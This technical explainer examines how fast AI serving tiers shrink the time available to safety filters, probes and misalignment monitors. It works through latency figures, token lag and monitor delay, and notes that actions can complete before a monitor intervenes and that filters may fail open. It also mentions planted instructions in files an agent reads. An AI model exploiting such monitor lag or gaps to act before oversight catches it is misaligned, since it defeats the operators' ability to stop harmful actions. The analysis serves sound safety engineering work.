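# Fast AI model serving and the time it leaves for safety checks

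## How fast serving works and where safety checks sit

Large language models power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They run in data centres, and people use them through an app or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Serving, also called inference, means running a trained model to answer requests. During 2026, AI companies began selling several fast tiers, which are paid service levels that run a model at several times its standard speed, in some cases more than ten times.

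The same companies check what goes into their models and what comes out. Some of these checks are filters, which can block or withhold text, and others are monitors, which watch a conversation or a piece of work and can raise an alarm or pause it. Speeding up the model does not make a check any faster. Models write in tokens, which are pieces of text, often a word or part of one. A check that takes a fifth of a second runs 10 tokens behind a model that writes 50 tokens per second, and 150 tokens behind one that writes 750. Whether the longer lag does any harm depends on where the check sits and whether anything waits for its result.

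### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so standard service at 50 tokens per second produces over 2,000 words a minute. That is roughly nine times as fast as an adult reads, so nobody could read all the output as it was generated even before the fast tiers existed. At 750 tokens per second, a model produces about a page of print every second.

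Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the machine processes the whole prompt at once and stores the result as an intermediate state. In decode, the model uses that state to write the answer one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Users notice the phases as separate delays. Time to first token is the wait before any output appears. It includes the network, any queue, prefill, and any check that has to finish before the model starts writing. Generation speed measures only decode, in output tokens per second for one request. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the first token a user sees may come long after the first token the model wrote.

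A seller can shorten one delay without changing the other. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, for example, increases output tokens per second but does not shorten the time to first token. Generation speed also differs from a machine's total output. A machine that serves a hundred requests at once, each at 50 tokens per second, produces 5,000 tokens per second, but no user gets fast service.

Decode is slow because the processor must fetch the weights it needs from memory again for every token. Weights are the numbers set during training, and a model has billions of them. If a model uses 100 billion weights per token and each takes up one byte, the machine must move 100 gigabytes for every token. Memory that delivers 8,000 gigabytes per second can then support at most 80 tokens per second for a single request, however fast the processor calculates. Real systems raise this limit by spreading the weights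 over several processors, though communication between the processors reduces the gain. Prefill largely avoids the problem because one fetch of the weights serves thousands of prompt tokens together.

### Speeding up decode

The most direct remedy is to keep the weights on the processor chip. GPUs, the processors that serve most models, hold the weights in separate memory chips nearby. Cerebras, a chip company, instead makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer. Er (2026), writing for the company in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, says each wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory. A large model does not fit on one wafer, so Cerebras spreads its layers over several, and each token passes through them in sequence. Chips designed by Groq also keep weights on the chip, but each has only a little memory, and a system such as the Groq 3 LPX links many of them. The speeds quoted for the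 LPX come from a small open model. Small models run fast on most hardware, so those speeds are little evidence of how fast the system would serve a leading model.

*Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026), also published by Cerebras, puts the wafer's memory bandwidth at 5,400 times that of a typical Nvidia GB300 GPU. That figure compares one very large chip with one ordinary one, and no customer sees a gain that large; the largest speedup that OpenAI advertises on Cerebras hardware is fourteenfold. Talpade also describes a system in which AMD GPUs do the prefill, then pass the intermediate state to Cerebras wafers for decode. In a production test in November 2026 on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, this gave five times the output per megawatt of power with no change in generation speed. Such systems don't make fast service any faster, but they make it cheaper and more plentiful,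 so more of the traffic that safeguards must cover may run at high speed.

GPUs can also generate each response faster if they serve fewer requests at once. Operators normally group requests into a batch, because one fetch of the weights can then produce a token for every request in the batch. Larger batches make each token cheaper but slow each request down, since the machine has more calculation and intermediate state to get through at every step. Smaller batches split the cost of the machine among fewer customers, which is one reason faster serving costs more.

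Speculative decoding saves trips to memory in another way. A small, quick draft model writes the next few tokens, say four. The large model then processes all four in one pass, much as it would process a piece of a prompt, and so fetches its weights once instead of four times. For each drafted token x the system compares q(x), the probability that the draft model gave the token, with p(x), the probability that the large model gives it at the same place. It accepts the token with probability

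min(1, p(x) / q(x)).

The system always accepts a draft token if the large model gives it at least as high a probability as the draft model did. If the draft model gave the word "disk" a probability of 60 percent and the large model gives it 30 percent, the system accepts the word half the time. At the first rejection, the system discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability under the large model, p(x), is higher than under the draft model, q(x). It draws them in proportion to p(x) − q(x). If the system accepts all four draft tokens, it gets a fifth token from the same run of the large model.

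The rule leaves the large model's output statistically unchanged. A token x enters the text either as an accepted draft, with probability min(p(x), q(x)), or as the replacement for a rejected draft, with probability max(0, p(x) − q(x)). These sum to p(x), the large model's probability for that token. The time saved depends on how often drafted tokens are accepted. If each is accepted with independent probability a, a draft of k tokens yields on average (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a) tokens per pass of the large model. With a = 0.8 and k = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens, though the time spent drafting offsets part of the gain. Text arrives in bursts, and predictable passages, such as routine code, come faster than unusual ones.

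Two other methods do change the model. The first is lower numerical precision, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data that each token requires, and going to 4 halves it again, but the small rounding errors can alter the output. The second is to serve a smaller model. OpenAI did this in February 2026 with a reduced version of its coding model, which *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) presents as the company's first model designed for real-time coding. *Two different tricks for fast LLM inference*, by the software engineer Goedecke, reports that Anthropic's fast option, launched at about the same time, served the company's actual best coding model at around 170 tokens per second, while OpenAI's served a notably less capable model at over 1,000. Sellers combine these methods and seldom disclose which ones they use, so it takes testing to find out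 whether a fast tier behaves like the standard one.

### Speeds on sale in 2026

Standard service on the leading models runs at roughly 50 to 65 tokens per second. Goedecke gives 65 for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) advertises 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, a fourteenfold speedup, which implies a standard speed of about 54.

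OpenAI now sells two levels of service above standard. Fast mode offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed. In *Fast mode for API Customers*, OpenAI promises enterprise customers a median above 80 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, 99 percent of the time. Ultrafast, the higher level, does not depend on any one kind of chip. The first version, for GPT-5.6 Sol, ran on Cerebras wafers. Nvidia's Harris (2026) explains in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* that the version for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. That version reaches about 300 tokens per second in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

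| Fast option | Launch | Generation speed | Model and hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 12 February 2026 | over 1,000 tokens/s | smaller model, Cerebras | OpenAI |
| Anthropic fast mode, Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | about 170 tokens/s | same model, hardware undisclosed | Goedecke |
| OpenAI Fast mode, GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 July 2026 | up to 2.5 times Standard | same model, hardware undisclosed | OpenAI |
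| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | 13 August 2026 (limited preview) | up to 750 tokens/s | same model, Cerebras | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | September 2026 | up to 8 times Standard | same model, Nvidia GPUs | Harris |

OpenAI offered the August preview of Ultrafast only to selected customers. By 8 October, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, any API user could run GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, on Ultrafast within rate limits. On 16 October, OpenAI extended Ultrafast to its Agents API, a service for building and running agents, which are models that take actions through tools in a loop, such as running code or sending messages.

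Anthropic's fast mode now runs on Claude Opus 5.5 and still offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed. Google's Priority tier, which Loher and Harrirou (2026) announced in April in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*, instead moves requests into a higher-priority queue. Google's *Priority inference* lists a price 75 to 100 percent above standard and a latency of "seconds", but makes no claim about tokens per second. Google customers who want faster decoding choose a faster model. One is Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) offers for everyday agent work. Another is Gemini 4 Neon, which Artificial Analysis measured at about 110 tokens per second in November, compared with 57 for its predecessor, Carbon (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Neon's ordinary speed is above the minimum that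 OpenAI guarantees for Sol on Fast mode. Someone who tunes a safeguard to 50 tokens per second and reserves the extra work for products labelled "fast" will miss models like Neon.

Speed can also change between requests. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, OpenAI may process some Fast mode requests at standard speed when a customer's traffic rises too quickly. Google also moves overflow from Priority to standard. Anthropic instead returns an error and lets the application decide whether to retry at standard speed. All three report in the response which tier served the request. A safeguard has to work at both speeds, and its logs should record which one applied.

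Customers get less than the advertised speedup because decode is only part of a task. OpenAI estimates a coding task's duration as the sum of generation time, prefill time, tool run time, and network overhead. Er reports that Cerebras measured a 5.6-fold end-to-end speedup for Sol Ultrafast on GDP-Val, a benchmark of professional work tasks. If decode ran fourteen times faster on that benchmark and nothing else changed, decode took about 88 percent of the original time, and everything else now takes nearly two-thirds of the shortened time. Alongside Codex-Spark, OpenAI also reduced the time spent outside decode, cutting the overhead of each round trip between client and server by 80 percent and the time to first token by half.

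### What customers buy speed for

The first use OpenAI lists is responding to outages, where the model reads logs and recent code changes and helps prepare a fix while the failure is still unfolding. OpenAI also lists checking financial transactions, answering callers without a pause in the conversation, and helping shoppers before they give up on a purchase. Its researchers expect to fit several rounds of experiments that they used to run overnight into one working day. Er adds another use, defending networks during a cyberattack.

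Coding agents benefit most obviously, because they write, run a tool, look at the result and write again, and Harris points out that a faster response matters most when a workflow repeats it many times. Many of the uses on these lists also place the model close to live systems, money or the public, under time pressure, and a customer who has paid to save seconds will be reluctant to lose them to a safety check. OpenAI does say that in its own incident work engineers "remain responsible for judgment and deployment".

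### One request and the checks along its way

Suppose an online shop's payment system fails at night. An engineer starts an agent on a fast tier, gives it access to the logs and code, and asks it to find and fix the fault. Safety checks can run at seven points in this process. The times below are order-of-magnitude estimates for common designs; companies publish few figures for their own systems.

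| Point | What the check reads | Usual time to a verdict or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the prompt, files and tool results | tens to hundreds of milliseconds |
| Inside the model | the model's internal numerical state | under a millisecond to a few milliseconds per token |
| Output | written text, whole or in pieces | tens of milliseconds for a small classifier, seconds for a large model |
| Before an action | the proposed tool call and its context | milliseconds for a fixed rule, seconds for a model, minutes or more for a person |
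| After the fact | the record of reasoning, text and actions | seconds to minutes for a monitor, hours to days for people |
| Account | patterns over many requests | hours to days |
| Shutdown | an alarm from any of the others | under a second for one response, minutes to days for a whole service |

The first check runs on the engineer's prompt before the model has written anything. The provider can make it a blocking check, which must finish before anything goes further, or a parallel check, which runs while the model processes the prompt. A quick input check can often finish during prefill, so the customer waits no longer than they would without it. A tier that speeds up only decode leaves about as much time for this check as before. For an agent, the input check also runs repeatedly, because every log file the agent opens is new input, and an attacker may have planted instructions in one.

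An activation classifier, or probe, is a small detector that reads the numbers a model computes as it generates each token, so it can run during decode without waiting for a finished sentence. Its work grows with the number of tokens, not with the time they take to generate, so it can keep up with a fast model if the serving hardware has spare capacity. Newer serving methods add some design requirements. Where GPUs handle prefill and wafers handle decode, a probe on the answer has to run on the wafer side. Under speculative decoding, the large model also computes internal states for drafted tokens that the system then rejects, and the probe's scores for those tokens must be discarded too.

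Once the model starts generating text, the provider can stream it to the engineer immediately or keep the latest stretch in a hold-back buffer until a filter has passed it. Application builders can also add their own filter. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let them request moderation scores for both the input and the generated output. The scores arrive in the same response as the text, so an application must hold the text until it has read the scores if it is to act on them. Whoever builds a blocking filter must also decide whether, if the filter does not finish in time, the system will fail open and let the text through or fail closed and stop it.

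Now the agent proposes a command that would restart the payment database. Nothing happens to the database until some software runs the command, and that software can wait as long as its designer chooses, however fast the model generates text. A fixed rule might forbid the command, a second model might judge it, or the engineer might have to approve it. On 30 October, OpenAI added an option of the second kind to its Agents API, which lets a model approve or deny supported tool and permission requests based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. A fast tier produces such requests more often but doesn't require anyone to answer them faster, although the customer is paying for the time spent waiting.

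If no one holds a command back, a monitor can still examine it afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra and other models as they work, and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that an action may finish before the monitor identifies a concern, and that stopping the conversation does not undo the action. OpenAI does not give a figure for its monitor lag, the time between a harmful action and the monitor's verdict on it. The monitor does not cover requests through Chat Completions, an older OpenAI interface, but it does cover those through the newer Responses API. Ultrafast requests go through the Responses API, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, so the monitor covers Astra on Ultrafast. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the application uses certain methods of carrying context from one request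 to the next. Without those methods, the developer will still get alerts if the project is set up to receive them.

According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company goes further when its own staff use the model. It monitors the full record of the model's work, including its written reasoning, and it required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before anyone could use it internally.

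Some misuse shows up only across many requests, none of them alarming by itself. For each account, OpenAI's safety dashboard lists blocked requests by end user, if the application attaches an identifier for each user. Since July, administrators have been able to set a monthly spending cap that cuts off requests when the account reaches it, and since October they have been able to choose which service tiers a project may use. An organisation without adequate checks for Ultrafast can therefore switch it off for a project until it has them.

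The last point is shutdown, which can be narrow or broad. The engineer can cancel a single response. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes a milder intervention called steering, in which a user sends a correction while the model is still working. The monitor can block a conversation, after which the API refuses further requests in it and offers no general way to resume. The shop can revoke the agent's passwords and access keys, and the provider can suspend an account or withdraw a model. None of these steps guarantees that work already under way has ended. When an OpenAI alert marks a request as paused, the company has registered a block, but the shop still has to check its own database to find out whether the restart went through.

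## Working out how much time a check has

If a check is to stop the next token, it has to finish before the model has written it. At 50 tokens per second that leaves 20 milliseconds, at 300 it leaves 3.3, and at 750 it leaves 1.3. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, express the comparison as a single number, the decision ratio:

ρ = r / g

Here r is the time the check needs for one decision, and g is the model's average time per token.

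When ρ is below 1, the verdict on a token arrives before the next token is ready, so the system can stop before sending it. The reader has still seen the token that caused the alarm, unless a buffer was holding it. When ρ is above 1, about ⌈ρ⌉ − 1 extra tokens go out before the check finishes, where ⌈ρ⌉ is ρ rounded up to a whole number. A check with a ratio of 1.5 lets one extra token through, and a check with a ratio of 7.1 lets seven through.

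### Measured ratios

Kavumba and colleagues at the Japanese company SB Intuitions built StreamGuard, a family of filters that estimate after each token how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be. They timed seven versions, with 0.3 to 8 billion weights, on Nvidia H100 GPUs. Each run started 1,024 tokens into a text and covered the next 1,024, and they averaged 100 runs per version.

The filters took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision. The smaller of the two models they were meant to monitor, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so the ratio of filter time to token time was 0.24 to 0.97. The larger model, with 70 billion weights, took 99.2 milliseconds per token on two GPUs, for a ratio of 0.02 to 0.10. Every filter took less time per decision than either model took per token, and Kavumba and colleagues conclude that filters of this kind can keep up with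 the models.

The filters can keep up with those two models. But one model takes 99.2 milliseconds per token, or about 10 tokens per second, which is only a fifth of the speed of standard commercial service. The other takes 9.8 milliseconds per token, or about 100 tokens per second. Faster services are now on sale, and they leave the filters less time to check each token.

| Generation speed | Time per token | Fastest filter (2.4 ms) | Slowest filter (9.5 ms) |
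|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 20 ms | ρ = 0.12, no extra tokens | ρ = 0.48, no extra tokens |
| 300 tokens/s | 3.3 ms | ρ = 0.72, no extra tokens | ρ = 2.9, two extra tokens |
| 750 tokens/s | 1.3 ms | ρ = 1.8, one extra token | ρ = 7.1, seven extra tokens |

Kavumba and colleagues used simple serving software and expect better software to speed up both the filter and the model. On a fast tier, the provider has already sped up the model this way, so the ratio holds only if the filter also runs on better software.

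The formula's result of seven tokens, or about five words, applies only to a single decision by a filter that is free to start at once. A filter that has to judge every token in turn falls further behind with each one, and after n tokens it is n × (ρ − 1) tokens behind. With a ratio of 7.1, the model has already written 142 tokens when the filter finishes the 20th. The filter can keep up by judging several tokens at a time, since reading a group of ten takes little more time than reading one. At 750 tokens per second, a check on every tenth token has 13.3 milliseconds, which is enough for even the slowest StreamGuard model.

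Published speeds for filters can overstate how fast a filter checks a single answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) reports 0.37 milliseconds per token for an open filter that scores every token of an answer. That figure is a step of 23.7 milliseconds divided by the 64 answers that one GPU was checking together. Each answer advances by only one token per step, or 42 tokens per second, which is slower than standard service, even though 0.37 milliseconds per token looks fast enough for any tier on sale. The 0.37 figure is useful for working out how many GPUs the filter needs, but the lag depends on the 23.7. Lenin and colleagues point out that, for a single answer, most of the step is overhead from launching the calculation, and that a known optimisation they did not apply would reduce it substantially.

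### Three ways to check an answer

Many filters read a sentence or a whole answer at a time. For these, the useful measure is the total time until the reader has the complete, checked text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this time under three arrangements. In these formulas, the answer has N tokens in M chunks, the model writes v tokens per second, and each check takes D seconds.

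If the filter checks the whole answer once, at the end:

T = N/v + D

If the model stops after every chunk and waits for the verdict:

T = N/v + M × D

If the model writes the next chunk into a hold-back buffer while the filter checks the current one:

T = N/v + (M − 1) × Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − N/(M × v))

The term N/(M × v) is the time the model takes to write one chunk. Δ is therefore how long each check keeps running after the next chunk is ready. The final D is the time to check the last chunk, when the model has nothing left to write.

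In Yu and colleagues' test data, the average answer has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and their filter takes 36 milliseconds per check. The chunks average only 10 tokens because the software splits the text at commas as well as full stops. Yu and colleagues replayed stored answers at simulated speeds between 20 and 320 tokens per second. The last row of the table applies their formulas to a speed beyond that range.

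| Generation speed | Writing alone | One check at the end | Every chunk blocks | Chunks checked in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s | 3.20 s | 3.24 s | 3.78 s | 3.24 s |
| 300 tokens/s | 0.53 s | 0.57 s | 1.11 s | 0.61 s |
| 750 tokens/s | 0.21 s | 0.25 s | 0.79 s | 0.59 s |

At 50 tokens per second, the parallel arrangement adds no more delay than a single check at the end. The model takes 200 milliseconds to write a chunk, so the filter is idle most of the time. At 750 tokens per second, the next chunk is ready after 13 milliseconds but must wait another 23 for the filter to finish checking the previous one. This wait occurs fifteen times during the answer.

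The changeover comes at the speed where writing a chunk takes exactly as long as checking one:

v = N / (M × D) = 10 / 0.036 ≈ 278 tokens per second

Above that speed, each check takes longer than writing a chunk, so the total time depends mostly on the checks. The third formula then reduces to N/(M × v) + M × D, the time to write the first chunk plus the time for 16 checks. Raising the model's speed from 300 to 750 tokens per second gets the complete answer to the reader only 20 milliseconds sooner. Even with an infinitely fast model, the complete answer would take 0.58 seconds.

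Larger chunks or simultaneous checks can move the changeover without changing the filter. At 750 tokens per second, a 27-token chunk takes 36 milliseconds to write, the same time the filter takes to check it, so the filter keeps up. Using six chunks instead of sixteen cuts the total time for writing and checking in parallel from 0.59 to 0.25 seconds, but delays the first text by about 20 milliseconds. Several checks can also run at once, because a check on one stretch of text doesn't depend on the verdict on the previous stretch. Three copies of the filter would keep up with speeds of up to about 830 tokens per second. Neither change shortens the 36 milliseconds each check takes, so neither helps if text goes out before its verdict.

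These calculations use an average check time, but real check times vary. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on the requests and answers of its customer-facing agents. In load tests on one GPU, the median check took no more than about 25 milliseconds, but at 50 requests per second the slowest 1 percent took 104 milliseconds or longer, excluding network time. At 750 tokens per second, a 25-millisecond check lags by about 19 tokens and a 104-millisecond check by 78. If slow checks occur independently, about 15 percent of answers with 16 checks include at least one from the slowest 1 percent, compared with 1 percent of answers checked only once, at the end.

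### If a longer text takes longer to check

The formulas use the same D for a whole answer as for one chunk. This is fairly accurate for SentGuard, because the filter rereads the question and everything written so far at each check, so its last check already covers the whole answer. But the 36 milliseconds is an average over short and long stretches, so the last check could take longer. In the worst case for this design, the time would rise in proportion to the amount of answer read. The whole answer is nearly twice as long as the average stretch, so checking it would then take 68 milliseconds, and the total at 750 tokens per second would be 0.28 seconds instead of 0.25.

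The ranking would change if the filter read each chunk on its own and took sixteen times as long for sixteen chunks. A single check at the end would then take 576 milliseconds, bringing the total to 0.79 seconds, the same as if every chunk blocked and slower than the parallel arrangement. At 750 tokens per second, the single check is the fastest of the three if it takes less than about ten times as long as a chunk check. At 300 tokens per second, it must take less than about twice as long.

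Measurements suggest that real filters are far from that limit for short answers. *MeshRT* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, read a prompt at about 80,000 tokens per second on Nvidia H200 GPUs. At that rate, reading 160 tokens takes 2 milliseconds, so nearly all the time in a 36-millisecond check must be independent of the answer's length. Reading an 8,000-token answer would take 100 milliseconds. The assumption fails there, but it makes little difference, because writing that answer takes more than 10 seconds even at 750 tokens per second.

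Filters that check an answer token by token can keep the time per check from growing as the answer gets longer. The HaloGuard filter carries a stored state from one token to the next, and its step took 22.6, 22.2 and 22.8 milliseconds at 128, 512 and 1,024 tokens into an answer.

Long texts are more likely to hit a length limit than a time limit. Lenin and colleagues trained their filter on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer answers, they score one window at the start and another at the end, which covers roughly twice that length. Uber's system rejects any prompt above its length cap before the filter reads it, and 2.1 percent of production traffic exceeds the cap.

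### A larger share of a shorter wait

In the example, the single check at the end accounts for 1 percent of the wait at 50 tokens per second and 14 percent at 750, although the check takes the same amount of time. If every chunk blocks, the share rises from 15 percent to 73. A model that writes fifteen times as fast therefore delivers the checked answer thirteen times as fast with one check at the end, five and a half times as fast with parallel checks on 10-token chunks, and less than five times as fast when every chunk blocks. This gives a company that charges extra for speed a reason to look for a faster check or to send the text before the check finishes.

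Uber's filter shows how a time limit can determine which check is used. Pal and colleagues define the filter's time budget as a fixed fraction of the application's total response time, which is less than 100 milliseconds for 90 percent of calls. Under this rule, halving the response time also halves the time for checking, even if nobody has decided that the risk is lower.

The latency target limited which models Pal and colleagues could use for the filter. Qwen3-VL-30B wrongly approved 7 percent of a set of adversarial requests, but its median time of 150 milliseconds was over the target. Uber deployed Qwen3-30B-A3B, which wrongly approved 15 percent of them but took a median of 95 milliseconds. Its other advantage was that it approved 99 to 100 percent of legitimate requests, compared with 96 to 99 percent for Qwen3-VL-30B. Pal and colleagues also ruled out models behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's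 APIs, because network and serving overhead kept them from meeting the target consistently.

Speed also makes it much easier to accept one of the stricter arrangements, which is to hold back the whole answer until a filter has passed it. At 50 tokens per second, the reader of a 160-token answer would wait 3.24 seconds to see anything. Checking the answer chunk by chunk shows the first words after 0.24 seconds, and few companies would give that up. At 750 tokens per second, the whole checked answer arrives after 0.25 seconds. With parallel checks on 10-token chunks, the first words would arrive after 0.05 seconds and the last after 0.59. Holding everything back therefore delays the first words by a fifth of a second but delivers the end of the answer sooner. It also lets the filter judge the complete text, and no one sees the beginning of an answer that the filter then blocks.

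The faster a model writes, the longer its answer can be before the wait becomes noticeable. If the designer allows one second in total and the check takes 36 milliseconds, the buffer can hold 48 tokens at 50 tokens per second, 289 at 300, and 723 at 750. 723 tokens is over 500 words, enough for most chat replies. A report of 5,000 tokens would still take nearly 7 seconds to write at 750 tokens per second, so long documents need checks along the way or a reader willing to wait.

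### Why checks do not speed up with the model

A filter running on the same fast hardware as the model won't necessarily speed up by the same factor. The speedup depends on how much of the filter's work is reading (prefill) and how much is writing (decode). The methods behind most fast tiers save time in decode, but nearly all of a classifier's work is prefill, because it reads the prompt or the answer and produces only a score or a single word.

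Calculation often limits prefill, and memory often limits decode (*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, 2026; Hu, Zhong and colleagues, *Characterizing Performance Tradeoffs in Heterogeneous GPU-Wafer-Scale Accelerator Systems*, 2026). In a joint service with Cerebras announced in March, Amazon's cloud company, AWS, likewise uses its own Trainium chips for prefill and Cerebras's wafers only for decode (AWS, 2026).

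He and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft Research, wrote their own serving software for Cerebras wafers and compared its reading and writing speeds with those of H200 GPUs on four open models. With both systems tuned for quick responses, the wafers wrote 4.5 to 7 times as fast as the GPUs but read only 0.43 to 0.75 times as fast. They explain that the wafer's 900,000 simple cores trade computing power for memory bandwidth. For the two models that need the most wafers, they projected the results from a smaller set-up. The table uses their results for GPT-OSS-20B, which combine measurements of the model's separate parts. The last two columns show calculated times for a classifier that reads 4,000 tokens and writes one, and for a reviewing model that reads the same text and then reasons for 1,000 tokens.

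| Hardware | Reading | Writing | Classifier | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 GPUs | 80,264 tokens/s | 393 tokens/s | 52 ms | 2.6 s |
| Cerebras wafers | 47,018 tokens/s | 2,770 tokens/s | 85 ms | 0.45 s |

Moving the classifier to the wafers makes it slower. For a text of this length, the wafers are faster only when the check generates more than about 16 tokens.

A classifier needs other ways to save time. At Uber, 93 percent of the tokens the filter reads are instructions and policy text that are the same in every call, so the system stores the result of reading them and processes only the new text. A filter that explains its verdict can also write the verdict first. In the system that *Protect* (2025) presents, the label for text arrives after a median of 65 milliseconds, and the system can then block the request before the explanation is finished. SentGuard's filter also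 writes its verdict before the supporting evidence, in an output of up to 64 tokens. The 36 milliseconds in the worked example is only enough time to write a few tokens on an ordinary GPU, so it probably covers the verdict but not the evidence.

Unlike other classifiers, filters that score every token as it arrives must fetch all their weights for each token, just as a model does in decode. The StreamGuard timings fit this: the filter with 8 billion weights took 9.5 milliseconds per step, and the Llama model of the same size took 9.8. Such a filter should gain from hardware built for decode. In tests by He and colleagues, a model with 9 billion weights needed 2.8 milliseconds per token on GPUs and 0.46 on wafers. A filter with the same step times, watching a model that writes 750 tokens per second, would have a ratio of 2.1 on GPUs and 0.35 on wafers. The wafer version would occupy two wafers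 that the provider could otherwise use to serve customers.

The reviewing model gains the most from wafers because it spends nearly all its time writing. It finishes almost six times as fast on them as on GPUs. But the customer's output speeds up 15 times, from 50 to 750 tokens per second, so more text is written before the reviewer reaches a verdict. A model writing 50 tokens per second produces 130 tokens before a reviewer on GPUs finishes. At 750 tokens per second, it produces about 335 if the reviewer runs on wafers and more than 1,900 if the reviewer stays on GPUs.

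## Filtering text while it is being written

A filter can judge an answer after every token, after every sentence, after a fixed number of tokens, or once at the end. Waiting longer gives it more context. A single token carries very little meaning, while a sentence usually contains a complete thought. Sometimes the filter needs the whole answer to tell whether a description of a crime ends in instructions or in a warning. Fixed-size chunks are the easiest to program, but they can cut a sentence in half.

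### What an early verdict costs

The simplest way to get an earlier verdict is to run a filter built for complete answers repeatedly on the text written so far. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested this with four filters they had trained on complete answers. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful answers that are flagged) into a score with a maximum of 100. On partial text, the filters' scores fell by between 3 and 14 points. The largest filter, with 7 billion weights, had the biggest drop. It still caught 98 percent of harmful answers, but it also flagged 37 percent of harmless ones.

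Part of the loss comes from repeated checking. One flag stops an answer, so every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a filter wrongly flags harmless text in 0.5 percent of checks. If the errors were independent, it would stop 8 percent of harmless answers after 16 checks and 55 percent after 160. The true figures are lower because consecutive checks cover nearly the same text, so real errors cluster. The rest of the loss arises because these filters were trained only on finished answers, and partial answers look different.

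Training a filter on unfinished text recovers most of the performance lost by judging an answer before it is complete. Kavumba and colleagues compared filters on six public test sets. StreamGuard, their token-by-token filter, averaged 81.9, about two points below the 83.6 averaged by the best filter that reads complete answers.

### Three ways to train on unfinished text

A filter that judges single tokens needs examples in which the harmful tokens are marked. Li and colleagues built such a set, FineHarm, from 29,000 answers, 44 percent of them harmful. They first tried comparing a safety-trained model with an uncensored version of it, and then asking a strong language model to point out the harmful words. Neither method gave sensible labels, so they settled on a rule of thumb. A language model marks each sentence as harmful or harmless, and within a harmful sentence every noun, verb and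 adjective counts as harmful, while words such as "of" and "the" do not. About a third of the words in the harmful answers are labelled harmful under this rule.

The filter they trained on these labels, the Streaming Content Monitor, makes two kinds of prediction during training: a score for each token and a score for the answer as a whole. A penalty ties the two together:

penalty = −log(1 − A + A × T)

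Here A is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and T is the highest score of any single token. The penalty is close to zero if A is low or T is high. It becomes large when the filter rates the answer as harmful but gives none of its tokens a high score. Training on complete answers therefore also shapes the filter's scores for single tokens. Without the penalty, the version with 1.5 billion weights drops from 97.9 to 92.5.

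In use, the filter relies only on the token scores, and the system stops the answer once the filter has flagged k tokens. With a low k, the system stops answers sooner but wrongly stops more of them. As k rises from 1 to 10, precision rises from about 84 to 98 percent and recall falls from about 99 to 91 percent. Li and colleagues suggest a small k for a children's service and a larger one for customer support.

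Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard, their filter that waits for a comma or a full stop, on 62,000 complete and partial conversations. Some came from a public safety dataset. For the rest, they generated harmful requests and collected both a safe and an unsafe answer to each. They cut the answers off at punctuation marks, more often near the first unsafe sentence, so that the training data would include many examples of the point where an answer becomes unsafe.

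Training on these partial answers made a large difference. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, a version trained only on complete answers caught 61 percent of harmful answers within the first two chunks, while the full version caught 89 percent. The size of the filter made almost no difference. On SentGuard's own test set, versions with 3 to 30 billion weights all caught just under 90 percent within two chunks. This is useful for a fast tier because a small filter keeps up more easily. General ability did not help much either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the same task on WildGuardTest without special training, caught 39 percent within two chunks and wrongly flagged 16 percent of safe answers, compared with 4.5 percent for SentGuard.

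Both filters look for harm that is already in the text. StreamGuard estimates where the answer is heading. To create its training targets, Kavumba and colleagues took unfinished answers and had four language models write four continuations of each. An existing whole-answer filter scored the 16 results between 0 and 1, and the average became the target:

V = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

In the paper's example, an answer that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a filter that looks for the first harmful token may pass it. But V is high if most continuations are harmful. An answer that has only reached "The" receives a low target, even if that particular answer later turned harmful, because "The" usually leads to harmless text. The system stops an answer after two unsafe verdicts in a row.

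StreamGuard's strictness depends on how the 16 scores are combined into a target. With the highest score as the target instead of the average, it stopped more harmful answers in time (95.1 percent instead of 92.6) but also flagged more safe ones (6.8 percent instead of 4.5). With the lowest score, it stopped only 82.5 percent in time. If the filter that scored the continuations misses some kinds of harm, the targets will miss them too. Small versions again did well. One with 1 billion weights, built on Google's Gemma, averaged 81.3 on the six test sets and took about 40 percent as long per decision as the version with 8 billion.

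### How early the alarms come

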